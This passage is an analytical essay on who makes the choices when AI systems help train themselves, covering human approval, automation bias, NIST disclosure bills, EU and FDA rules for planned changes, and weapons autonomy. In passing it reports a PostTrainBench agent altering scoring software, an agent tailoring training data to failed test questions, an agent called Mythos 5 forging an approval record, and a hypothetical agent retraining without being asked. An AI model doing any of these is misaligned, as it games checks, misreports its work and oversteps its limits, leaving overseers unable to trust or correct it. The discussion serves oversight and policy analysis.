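| SEAL, puzzles | People pick the puzzles and the ways to vary them | The model picks from that menu | People supply the right answers | The model sets the learning rate and number of passes, and people set the rest | People's program keeps self-edits that worked |
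| Absolute Zero | The model writes tasks of three types that people set | People's program admits tasks that pass its checks | People write the rewards | People set the method | Every update carries over automatically |
| Weight editing | People supply the practice problems | The model picks which ones to study and test on | People set the target | The model writes the edit, within limits | The model decides, after a test that people wrote |
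| PostTrainBench | The agent searches the internet, and people rule out some data | The agent | People pick the test | The agent picks the method | The agent picks a version, and a judge that people set up can disqualify it |

In every row, people decided what counts as success, so all of these systems worked towards goals that people had set. The other columns vary a great deal, and no system has the same party in all five.

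### Whether a human-written rule always remains

People also wrote an outermost rule for each of these systems, such as SEAL's outer loop. They could hand over more of it to the model. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model might write its own test questions, so that people wouldn't have to supply them. But somebody would still have to write a rule for determining which questions were good. If every chain of rules ends with one that a person wrote, it may seem that whatever a learning system does to itself should be attributed to people.

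The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed designs that seem to avoid this regress. In a 1992 thought experiment, he described a "self-referential" neural network that can modify all its own weights, including those that control how it makes modifications. According to Fan and colleagues' summary, his later Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. This includes the program that searches for proofs, so the machine can also replace its procedure for improving itself.

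Someone who thinks a human rule always remains can answer that the first rewrite still has to pass the original test. A person gave the machine its starting program, its assumptions and its definition of "useful". If the machine later replaces that definition, it does so because it proved, by the old definition, that the new one would be better. Every later version is therefore justified by a chain of proofs that starts from something a person wrote.

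The opposite answer is that this shows only that a human-written rule came first. SEAL's outer loop runs in every round, and if the researchers edit it, the model will learn to write different self-edits. Once a Gödel machine had replaced every line of its original program, editing the original file would change nothing. Its designers would still be a structuring cause of what it did, in Dretske's sense, but they could no longer correct it by changing their rule. The ability to correct the result was the most practical reason for crediting the selection in case 2 to the engineers.

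The second answer seems better because people can check whether a rule still governs a system. That depends largely on what the system can access. In early trials of PostTrainBench, an agent altered the scoring software to inflate its results. While it could do that, the human-written test was not really outermost. The researchers responded with stricter instructions and a second model to look for cheating. In the later weight-editing sessions, the researchers confined the model's code to its own working folder, so it could not change how they scored its edits.

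Even if a human-written rule always remained, that would not settle who made a particular choice, because by that reasoning the designers made the choice in all five cases. The agent in case 5 came from a training procedure that people wrote, so its unrequested retraining would count as its designers' choice too.

However, a person can define success strictly enough to determine the content as well. For example, when someone asks a calculator for the square root of 169, the request allows only one answer, 13.

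The eight weight-editing sessions test whether the researchers' definition of success determined the content of the edit. The sessions had the same task, tools and starting weights, and differed only in the random seed used to generate the model's replies. Three sessions produced different submitted edits and five ended in withdrawals, so the definition left the content open. This also somewhat weakens the case for attributing the edits to the model, because if a random seed determined which edit it found, the edit may not reflect a stable preference.

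The model's ability clearly mattered, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the successful edits. Fan and colleagues gave smaller models from the same family essentially the same task and tools. The smallest made no edit, the next withdrew all its edits after they failed every test, and a third submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

### Attributing each decision separately

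These systems are a good reason to attribute each decision separately instead of looking for one author of the whole process. In SEAL, for example, the researchers set the learning rate in one experiment and the model sets it in the other, so neither can be credited with that choice for SEAL as a whole. Separate attribution also avoids relying on what a system is called. The same software could be described as "self-adapting", which suggests that the model does everything, or as an "automated training pipeline", which would suggest that people do.

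There is no natural way to count decisions. Choosing the training data in SEAL could count as one decision or as two, since the prompts show that people chose the form and the model chose the wording. A company could exploit this by listing 20 small decisions by its engineers alongside a single decision by its model and calling the process 95% human. A list of decisions is useful only if it also records how much each one left open. The puzzle form in SEAL and the instructions in PostTrainBench both let a model choose how to train, but the form offered only 32 combinations and a few numbers, while the instructions allowed almost any method the agent could find.

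One party's decision can also undermine another's. PostTrainBench defined success as a higher test score, and the agents chose the training data. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training data to target those failures. This made a higher score weaker evidence that the model had gained the general skill. The table correctly credits people with choosing the measure of success, but it doesn't show that an agent's choice of data partly defeated their purpose in choosing it.

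Some results can't be attributed to any of the five decisions. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. This loss came from applying the updates in sequence, and neither the researchers nor the model chose it. Attribution by decision can therefore assign such an effect to no one, although the people who decided to keep updating the model may still be responsible for it.

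These difficulties don't justify going back to a single verdict, which would have the same problems and hide them. In case 3, the engineers decided to train the assistant, asked for a certain kind of example and wrote the test, while the model wrote the examples. If they had asked for "difficult refund requests", they would have chosen the subject and the model would have chosen the particular requests. If they had asked only for "anything that would make you better at your job", the model would have chosen the subject too, even with the same test and training program.

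## When human approval makes a change a human decision

Companies often require a person to approve what a model proposes before it takes effect. In case 3, an engineer might have to sign off on each week's batch of practice examples before it is used in training. The model would still write the examples, but the company might claim that a person chose the training data.

Human approval makes a change partly a human decision. Someone who approves a change chooses it over making no change, but not over the other changes the model could have proposed. Similarly, a president who signs a bill decides that it will become law, but the legislature decided what is in it.

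Someone who approves a change may specify very little of its content. If the shop in case 2 has 40,000 transcripts, there are about 2³⁸⁷² ways to pick 500 of them, so specifying one selection takes almost 3,900 bits of information. A yes or no to the whole batch supplies at most 1 bit. An engineer who read the batch and struck out 25 transcripts would supply about 140 bits. These figures measure how far a decision narrows down the possibilities, not how much it matters, since a single "no" might prevent a disaster. But they suggest treating the adoption of a change and the choice of its content as separate questions. The engineer can have decided to adopt a change even though the model determined nearly all of its content.

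### Approving a change, a rule or nothing in particular

An engineer can approve or refuse each change before it takes effect, or can approve a rule in advance and so accept whatever changes it produces, as the engineers in case 2 did when they adopted the entropy formula. Some laws already accept advance approval of planned changes. Approval is in name only if the person who signs doesn't know what the change is or could not realistically refuse it.

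Advance approval is sometimes the only kind that involves any thought, because changes can come too fast for people to review each one. Autonomous weapons can act too fast for a commander to control each action, so *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which people would draw up before such a weapon goes into use. At Cursor's pace of about one new version every five hours, an engineer who had to approve every batch would soon be approving them unread, since reading 500 transcripts at two minutes each would take almost 17 hours. The engineer could instead spend a week deciding on a good rule in advance.

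When engineers approve a rule in advance, how much they decide depends on how much the rule excludes. If they approved "whatever the agent thinks will help", they would have excluded almost nothing, and it would be hard to credit them with any particular change. Advance approval can also go out of date, for example when a broken web form starts to supply most of the uncertain transcripts.

Approval in name only is harder to recognise, because it can leave the same paperwork as careful review. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes how people can lose the ability to steer a system while they remain technically "in-the-loop", or legally liable for it. An engineer following the same procedure throughout might read every batch in January, skim them in March and sign them unopened by June.

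### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have worked out what human control requires mostly in debates about weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts guidance control, an idea from the literature on free will, to try to close the responsibility gap that Matthias had described. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons.

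They set two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons called for something else. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Tracking resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a choice depends on its effects, except that tracking concerns people's reasons rather than the system's own goal, whatever that may be.

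Suppose an engineer approves 500 model-chosen examples without reading any of them. If the entropy rule picked them, as in case 2, tracking may well hold, because the engineers think confusing transcripts are worth learning from and the rule finds confusing transcripts. But the approval contributes nothing to tracking, since the rule would pick the same examples without it. If the broken web form filled the batch with useless messages, the rule would no longer serve the engineers' reasons, and an engineer who did not read the batch would not notice.

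A batch can also be traced to a person without a signature, since the engineer who wrote the rule may understand it and accept responsibility for its results. If that engineer has left the company and the one who signs doesn't know how the rule works, there may be nobody to whom the signed batch can be traced.

Suppose the agent in case 4 picked the examples. A well-behaved agent might respond closely to the manager's reasons, so tracking could hold even if no person examined its picks. Tracing is harder to meet, because the engineer who signs doesn't know how the agent chose the examples or what the assistant will learn from them, and so can't be the person tracing requires. The engineer may still be accountable for signing without reading the examples, but that doesn't mean the engineer chose them.

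A careful approver improves tracking. *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies the tracking condition to the "human-AI system", which includes the people. An entropy rule combined with an engineer who rejects batches full of web-form errors responds to the company's reasons better than the rule alone. So one test of an approval is whether the person would have refused a bad change. If they would have approved anything, the decision to adopt the change was not really theirs.

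### Which reasons and which people

The two conditions don't settle whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track their more distant ones. Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions, for example, served the engineers' immediate reason, avoiding bad edits, at the expense of their larger one, helping people write code. An engineer who checked only the quality of the edits before approving that version would have found nothing wrong.

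The same work discusses an argument that a system should track the reasons people ought to act on, not just the ones that do move them. This matters for approvals because an engineer with 30 batches to sign on a Friday afternoon is influenced by wanting to go home. An agent that responded to this might learn to propose bland batches with reassuring summaries, which would be approved quickly. Few people would call this control, even though the agent would be responding to a human reason.

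Another dispute is over how many people must meet the conditions. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reads Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as requiring only that both conditions hold for some of the people involved. This is sensible for a system too complicated for any one person to understand completely. But a company with 200 engineers can nearly always find someone who understands the selection rule, even if that person has never heard of the batch in question. For an approval to count, the person who understands the change should probably also have been able to stop it.

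Even when both conditions clearly hold, they don't show that a person chose the content of a change. A good manager may understand an employee's work, accept responsibility for it and step in when it goes wrong, while the employee makes most of the choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were asking who controls a system and answers for it. Their conditions help decide whether an approver really adopted a change, but not who came up with it.

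### Reviewers who follow the machine

An engineer who reads every example may still approve bad ones because the model suggested them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

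| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists looked at every image, and even the very experienced ones did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Reading X-rays differs from reviewing training data, and radiologists might be more careful with real patients. But engineers going through hundreds of routine transcripts are probably not much less prone to the same mistake.

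In a related study of code, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant used a model from 2022, so the experiment is weak evidence about the quality of code that AI writes in 2026. The participants' misplaced confidence is more relevant, because an approver who feels sure about a change has little reason to check it again.

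Better models could make this problem worse. If 99% of a model's proposals are good, an engineer who approves all of them without looking will be right 99% of the time, so a good track record is poor evidence that a person exercised any judgement.

A company could plant errors in training data to check whether the engineer who approves it is reviewing it. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags to see whether screeners notice. The company could add ten plainly bad transcripts to a batch of 500 and remove them before training. An engineer who catches nine is reviewing the data, but one who catches none is probably approving it without reading it. The company could also have the engineer rate a few transcripts before seeing which ones the model picked, so the model's choices can't influence the ratings.

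### Measuring the human share of AI development

In August 2026 the US representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill about how much of AI development happens without people. It would amend the law governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests some AI models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

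Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), NIST's director could sign such an agreement with the developer of a frontier system, meaning one of the most advanced, only if the developer agreed to disclose on request how far AI had helped to research or develop the system. The bill lists three examples of what the director could ask for:

- a measure of this that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
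- an estimate of how far the developer used AI in this way "without human review"
- a description of the method behind the estimate

NIST would also have to test whether the system could do AI research autonomously. A developer that signed no testing agreement would not have to disclose anything under these terms.

The bill does not define "human review". Suppose that AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training code. Engineers read 50 of them carefully and click "approve" on another 850 without reading them. The remaining 100 go through automatically under a rule that a manager accepted in advance. If a click counts as review, AI made 10% of the changes without human review. If review requires reading, the figure is 95%. If clicking and accepting the rule both count, it is zero. The director could learn which definition a company had used by asking for its method, but could not compare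 two companies that had used different ones.

Rep. George Whitesides says that federal evaluators need to understand "who is actually training and improving these models" (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Companies' published figures show how hard it is to answer that with a percentage. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but humans remained involved.

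The 88% figure is the share of code changes that people steered or contributed to, so it might include both an engineer who told an agent to try a different approach and one who rewrote half of its code. It doesn't measure who wrote the code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the 75% of Google's new code that AI generates. So people write about 25% of the new code, steer or contribute to about 88% of changes, and by Google's account review all of the code that AI writes. These figures cover different groups of staff and different units of work, but they don't contradict one another.

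A count of code changes can also miss choices that never appear in code. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at Google DeepMind decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and control part of the computing budget. The lab has not said how large that part is. An agent's decision to cancel a promising line of research might matter more than hundreds of code changes, and it might not involve changing any code.

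OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, so people accounted for about 24% of the total working time. Yet OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the text that its agents produced, but this is weaker evidence of human direction than it sounds, because a plan can be as short as "Drop this project".

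OpenAI also found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. As with Google's figure, an intervention might mean correcting a file name or setting a new goal.

### One objective and a thousand edits

All these measures either count large and small decisions equally or weight them by something, such as time, that has little to do with their importance. Suppose two shops each change their support assistant 1,001 times in a year. One change sets a new objective, and the other 1,000 are small edits in pursuit of it. In shop A, a manager sets the objective and agents make the edits without review. In shop B, an agent sets the objective without review, and engineers carefully review the edits.

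Suppose also that the new objective changes the assistant's replies in 40% of conversations, perhaps because the assistant now tries to avoid giving refunds, and that the edits together change replies in another 3%.

| | Human share, counting decisions | Human share, weighted by conversations changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A: a person sets the objective | 1 of 1,001, or 0.1% | 40 of 43, or 93% |
| Shop B: people review the edits | 1,000 of 1,001, or 99.9% | 3 of 43, or 7% |

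Shop B could truthfully report that people had reviewed 99.9% of its changes, even though an agent had decided what the assistant was for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe the difference. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it arranges goals in a hierarchy, with lower-level goals serving higher-level ones. Someone can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. Shop A's manager is roughly in that position, provided that the edits serve the objective and the manager can still change it.

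Weighting by effect is better than counting, but it doesn't give an exact human share either. The objective changed replies partly because agents made edits to pursue it, and those edits would have been different under another objective. Anyone who splits the total effect between the objective and the edits has to decide where to count the effects they produced together. The percentages in the table therefore show that counting can badly misstate the human share, but a regulator should not ask companies to report such figures to one decimal place.

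### What a record of approval has to show

A regulator would learn more from records of a few important approvals than from a percentage. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) proposes something similar for research written with AI. Scholars would log their reasons for individual decisions so that readers could check whether a person had understood and endorsed each one.

For case 4, a useful record might state that the agent proposed retraining the assistant on 500 transcripts from angry customers. An engineer read 60 of them, chosen at random, removed three that contained home addresses, and looked at the results of a trial run. Before approving the change, the engineer wrote down that they would refuse it if the assistant's answers to polite customers got worse. The engineer then approved it, and training began an hour later.

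The condition for refusal is evidence of tracking, because it shows which reasons could have led to a different decision. Records that the engineer had sometimes refused before would strengthen that evidence. The reading and the trial run are evidence of tracing, because they show what the engineer was in a position to understand. The timing of the approval also matters, because an approval given after training has started may only ratify what has already happened.

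The record should also include how much of the batch the engineer reviewed, since this limits what they could have known. If 25 of the 500 transcripts were bad, a random sample of 60 would include none of them only about 4% of the time. If just five were bad, it would include none about 53% of the time. So the engineer can reasonably take responsibility for the general character of the batch, but can hardly have chosen to include one odd transcript they never saw.

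When someone approves a rule in advance rather than a particular batch, the record should describe what kinds of change the rule allows, what the approver expected from them and when the approval expires. Somebody also has to confirm that later changes stayed within those limits. Otherwise the company hasn't shown that a person approved the change in question.

None of this helps if the agent can alter the record or make up an approval, as Mythos 5 did. The record therefore needs to identify a human approver by a means the agent cannot imitate, such as a physical security key, and the company has to store the record where the agent cannot access it. The record also needs a digital fingerprint of the exact data and code, so that nobody can swap the 500 transcripts for others after the engineer signs.

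## How existing law treats changes planned in advance

A regulator that certifies a product normally examines one version of it. If the product keeps learning after it goes on sale, it may differ from that version within a week. Few companies could sell such a product if every update needed a new certificate, but a certificate that covered every possible update would be worthless. As a compromise, European and American regulators both approve a range of future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes, and updates that fit the description need no new approval.

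### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use in hiring or that keep lifts or medical devices safe. Before release, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A shop's customer-support assistant is probably not high-risk, so suppose the shop uses the arrangement in case 2 to rank job applications. Every week, the ranking system retrains on the 500 applications on which its confidence was lowest.

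Under Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if the same company continues to use it. For systems that continue to learn, however, changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes.

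Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail the planned changes to the system and its performance, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The shop might write that the system will retrain weekly by the entropy rule, on applications for the same kinds of job. A new version would replace the old one only if its recommendations matched those of experienced recruiters on at least 90% of a fixed set of test cases and it recommended men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other.

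The exception for "pre-determined" changes must allow a provider to fix a procedure and its limits in advance and leave the details to training. Nobody can know a model's future weights in advance, so if the provider had to know the exact change, the exception would almost never apply to the learning systems it was written for. The Act doesn't specify how narrow the limits have to be. Official technical standards might eventually do so, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service keeps up to date.

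The Act does not state that a planned change is the provider's own choice, but the practical effect is similar. The provider assessed the weekly retraining as part of the system and remains answerable for it. If an agent retrained the ranking system without being asked, as in case 5, the change would be unplanned, and the shop would need a new assessment if the change affected compliance or the intended purpose. No official would have to decide whether the agent or an employee had made the choice. Under Article 25, another company that makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties, but the Act has no category for an AI system that does so.

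Calling the range "pre-approved" is a slight overstatement in this example, because the provider of a hiring system carries out the conformity assessment itself. The shop would both set the limits and approve them, although the authorities could later inspect its documents. No one has had to rely on the exception yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as lifts from 2 August 2028.

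### Change plans for AI medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an exception that lets the manufacturer make changes without a new submission if they are consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has authorised for the device.

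The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI devices recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

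Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was one of the first AI devices to have such a plan, before Congress had written the plans into law. The software shows a nurse without specialist training how to move the probe to take ultrasound images of the heart. If a plan for software like this lists retraining on more images, the manufacturer can retrain it, run the tests in the protocol and release the new version if it passes.

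A change can fall outside the range because the plan doesn't list it or because the manufacturer didn't follow the protocol. Software that began to diagnose heart failure from the images would have a new intended use, which a plan for guiding the probe would not cover. A retrained version that failed its accuracy test would also be outside the plan, even though the plan listed retraining. The manufacturer couldn't bring that version within the plan by lowering the pass mark afterwards.

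The wording of the test matters because small changes accumulate. Suppose a plan allows each new version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version before it. After ten updates, a device that started at 95% could be at 85% without breaking the rule. If the plan instead compares every version with the one the FDA examined, it never allows accuracy below 94%. Congress set a related limit on manufacturers that want to show that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. They may compare the new device only with the version the FDA authorised, not with a version since changed under a plan.

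The FDA also wants the listed changes to be specific enough to test. A plan to make "any change that improves performance" would exclude very little, and so would the engineers' approval of whatever an agent thinks will help.

### Liability for products that keep learning

Planning a change in advance helps a manufacturer much less once somebody has been hurt. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. The injured person must generally show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the damage. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, such as when a chatbot wrongly refuses a refund.

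A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This responds almost directly to Matthias's argument about the learning lift. The executive's long wait would not count as damage. But if the lift learned to shorten waits by closing its doors sooner, and they broke someone's arm, the manufacturer could not escape liability just by pointing out that no engineer chose the new timing.

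Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that is still within their control. Control includes making or consenting to changes, and also merely being able to supply updates. A company that can send new software to its learning lifts therefore keeps some responsibility for what they learn, even if their doors were safe at installation and the company never checks on them.

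Another defence applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can limit this defence. Matthias's manufacturer would presumably raise it. But engineers have long known that a system rewarded for short waits may shorten them in dangerous ways, so a court might well conclude that this kind of defect was discoverable, even if the exact door timing was not.

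A change within a pre-approved range can still make a product defective. If an insulin pump's planned retraining leads it to give a patient too much insulin, the manufacturer may not need a new conformity assessment, but the patient can claim compensation.

Planning affects how long people have to claim. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product goes on the market, but a substantial modification restarts the period, and such modifications can result from continuous learning, according to the preamble. The directive uses the test of "substantial" from product-safety law where that law has one, so the AI Act's exception for planned changes probably applies here too. If so, a lift sold in 2027 that learned only within its planned range would be free of most new claims after 2037. If learning outside that range substantially modified the lift in 2035, the period for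 the modified lift would run until 2045.

Under the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), these rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products.

### Weapons that select their own targets

American military policy classifies weapons by whether a machine or a person selects the targets. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets" without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may still track those targets, rank them and decide when to fire.

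Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model in an area ten kilometres square. People wrote the target profile, the description that the drone compares with what its sensors detect. Under the directive's definitions, the drone still selects the tanks it hits. Selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", is not a specific group. The definitions therefore conflict with the short argument that whoever writes a rule makes its choices, which implies that people selected every tank the drone hits.

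Governments and other organisations disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose view is similar to the Pentagon's, treats a weapon launched with a general target profile as autonomous because the person who launches it doesn't choose the specific target or even know what it will be. British military doctrine in 2017 was much stricter, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's broader intent. By that standard, a drone that matches shapes to a profile is only automated, and its selections are easier to attribute to the people who programmed it.

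A defender of the claim that people select can also point out that a description sometimes fits only one thing. If there is only one tank of the right model in the area, "any tank of this model" identifies it as surely as a serial number would. The directive partly accepts this for homing missiles that find their target after launch. Such a missile is semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the only targets in its sensor's view are those the operator selected. If an operator has selected three tanks and the sensor switches on above only those three, the missile can pick only from them. If five others have driven into view by then, it may pick any of the eight. The missile's software is the same in both situations, so whether the selection is the operator's depends on what the operator knows about the area.

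That knowledge can go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether doing so would count as selecting targets itself.

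The directive's answer seems right for weapons. A tank of the right model might be next to a school, or its crew might be surrendering, and a profile written a month earlier can't include either fact. It matters whether anyone judged the particular tank, because somebody has to.

The same definition would attribute the selection in case 2 to the rule, because "the transcripts the model is least sure of" is a general class, like a model of tank. For the selection to count as theirs, the engineers would have to pick individual transcripts, or perhaps a particular group such as all the chats from yesterday's website failure. But the directive requires little for something to count as selecting. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which has detected and attacked enemy radars since the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A weapon can qualify as autonomous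 without learning anything, and without passing Kenton and colleagues' test of whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects.

People can also decide whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous by how they use it, without changing its software. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that, according to the company's chief executive in 2023, an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. The drone was therefore semi-autonomous in practice.

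The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Some defensive systems that an operator supervises are exempt. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that many officials and commentators wrongly believe the directive requires a human "in the loop". It instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 version dropped "human" from the phrase "human operator". This probably changed little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. That definition also means a company could not make a weapon count as semi-autonomous by having a second AI system pick the targets.

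These definitions may change. In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A Senate committee's draft defence bill from the same month would write the review process into law. It would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their target selection, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. Such records would help show whether an operator picked a particular tank or only gave a description that it matched.

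### Why the answers differ

| Law or policy | What has legal consequences | Effect of planning in advance | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | No new assessment for a planned change | To keep systems in use within what somebody has assessed |
| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the plan | No new submission for a change within the plan | To keep devices safe without reviewing every update |
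| EU product liability | A defect that causes damage | Little protection, except perhaps through the ten-year limit | To compensate injured people |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon's ability to select a particular target without an operator | A target profile does not make the operator the one who selects | To prevent attacks that nobody intended |

The AI Act's rule concerns a policy, the kinds of change a learning system is planned to make, while Directive 3000.09 concerns an instance, the selection of a particular target. The difference is like that between the tax official's audit order and the case of the dentist who happened to fall under it. A product-safety official mainly needs to know whether somebody has checked the kind of change a system will make, whereas an officer responsible for an attack needs to know whether somebody has considered this target. The rules look inconsistent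 if they are read as theories of who chooses, because the AI Act would then attribute a learning system's planned changes to the provider, and the Directive would attribute a programmed weapon's selections to the weapon.

The directive can impose product liability on a company for a change without any finding that the company foresaw or chose it. An overdose hurts a patient just as badly whether or not the manufacturer foresaw the pump's new behaviour, and making the manufacturer pay gives it a reason to design pumps that don't learn dangerous things.

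### Limits of the comparison with a ban

Pre-approving a range of changes depends on a fairly clear idea of what the product is for. The FDA can tell that diagnosing heart failure is outside a plan for guiding an ultrasound probe. A general-purpose agent has no narrow purpose, and an agent that improves itself might gain an ability that nobody thought to list or test for. The accuracy limits that work for a hiring system would not detect this, since the agent could become better at hacking and still pass every test in the plan.

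Product law also relies on mistakes being survivable. A manufacturer can withdraw a faulty device, and a court can order compensation. People often want to ban self-improving AI because they fear a system that nobody could switch off or correct, and liability after the event offers little protection against such a system.

Directive 3000.09 is a policy that a government department applies to its own weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities. A ban on self-modification would have to bind private companies, which would have a strong commercial reason to describe their systems as semi-autonomous.

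A learning system that picks its training data also differs from a drone that picks a tank, because its choice alters the weights that will determine its next pick. The drone's software stays the same, and the next drone will pick by the same profile. Other provisions of Directive 3000.09, on modified weapons, are more relevant to systems that change. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment come to differ so much that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. This requirement applies whether an engineer rewrote the algorithm or the weapon learned a new one.

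## What each attribution does to a ban on self-modification

Product-safety law can usually be applied without determining who chose a change, but a ban on AI that improves itself often can't, because the words "improves itself" exclude so little. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from the office of US congressman Jay Obernolte, defines AI to include any artificial system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets". A law that used this definition and banned AI that improves itself would ban much of the AI it defined. Drafters therefore add other words, and in several proposals, applying those words requires deciding whether a person or the system made a choice.

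### Wording that depends on who acted

The Beijing red line requires "explicit human approval and assistance", so a company would need both. If an engineer approves an agent's plan to retrain itself and the agent then does all the work, a person has approved the change but nobody has assisted. In case 2, the engineers assisted by writing the rule, but they may never have explicitly approved this week's update. IDAIS extended the line to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a company couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that its model had improved only a successor. The line would still permit what the agents in PostTrainBench did, because they trained models much weaker than themselves.

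The Beijing statement is a non-binding recommendation by scientists. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal from 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It does not mention self-improvement, so negotiators would have to decide whether to include it and what would count as human approval.

Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act depends on whether a model acted "on its own". According to Stan's summary, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, with each improvement helping to produce the next, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

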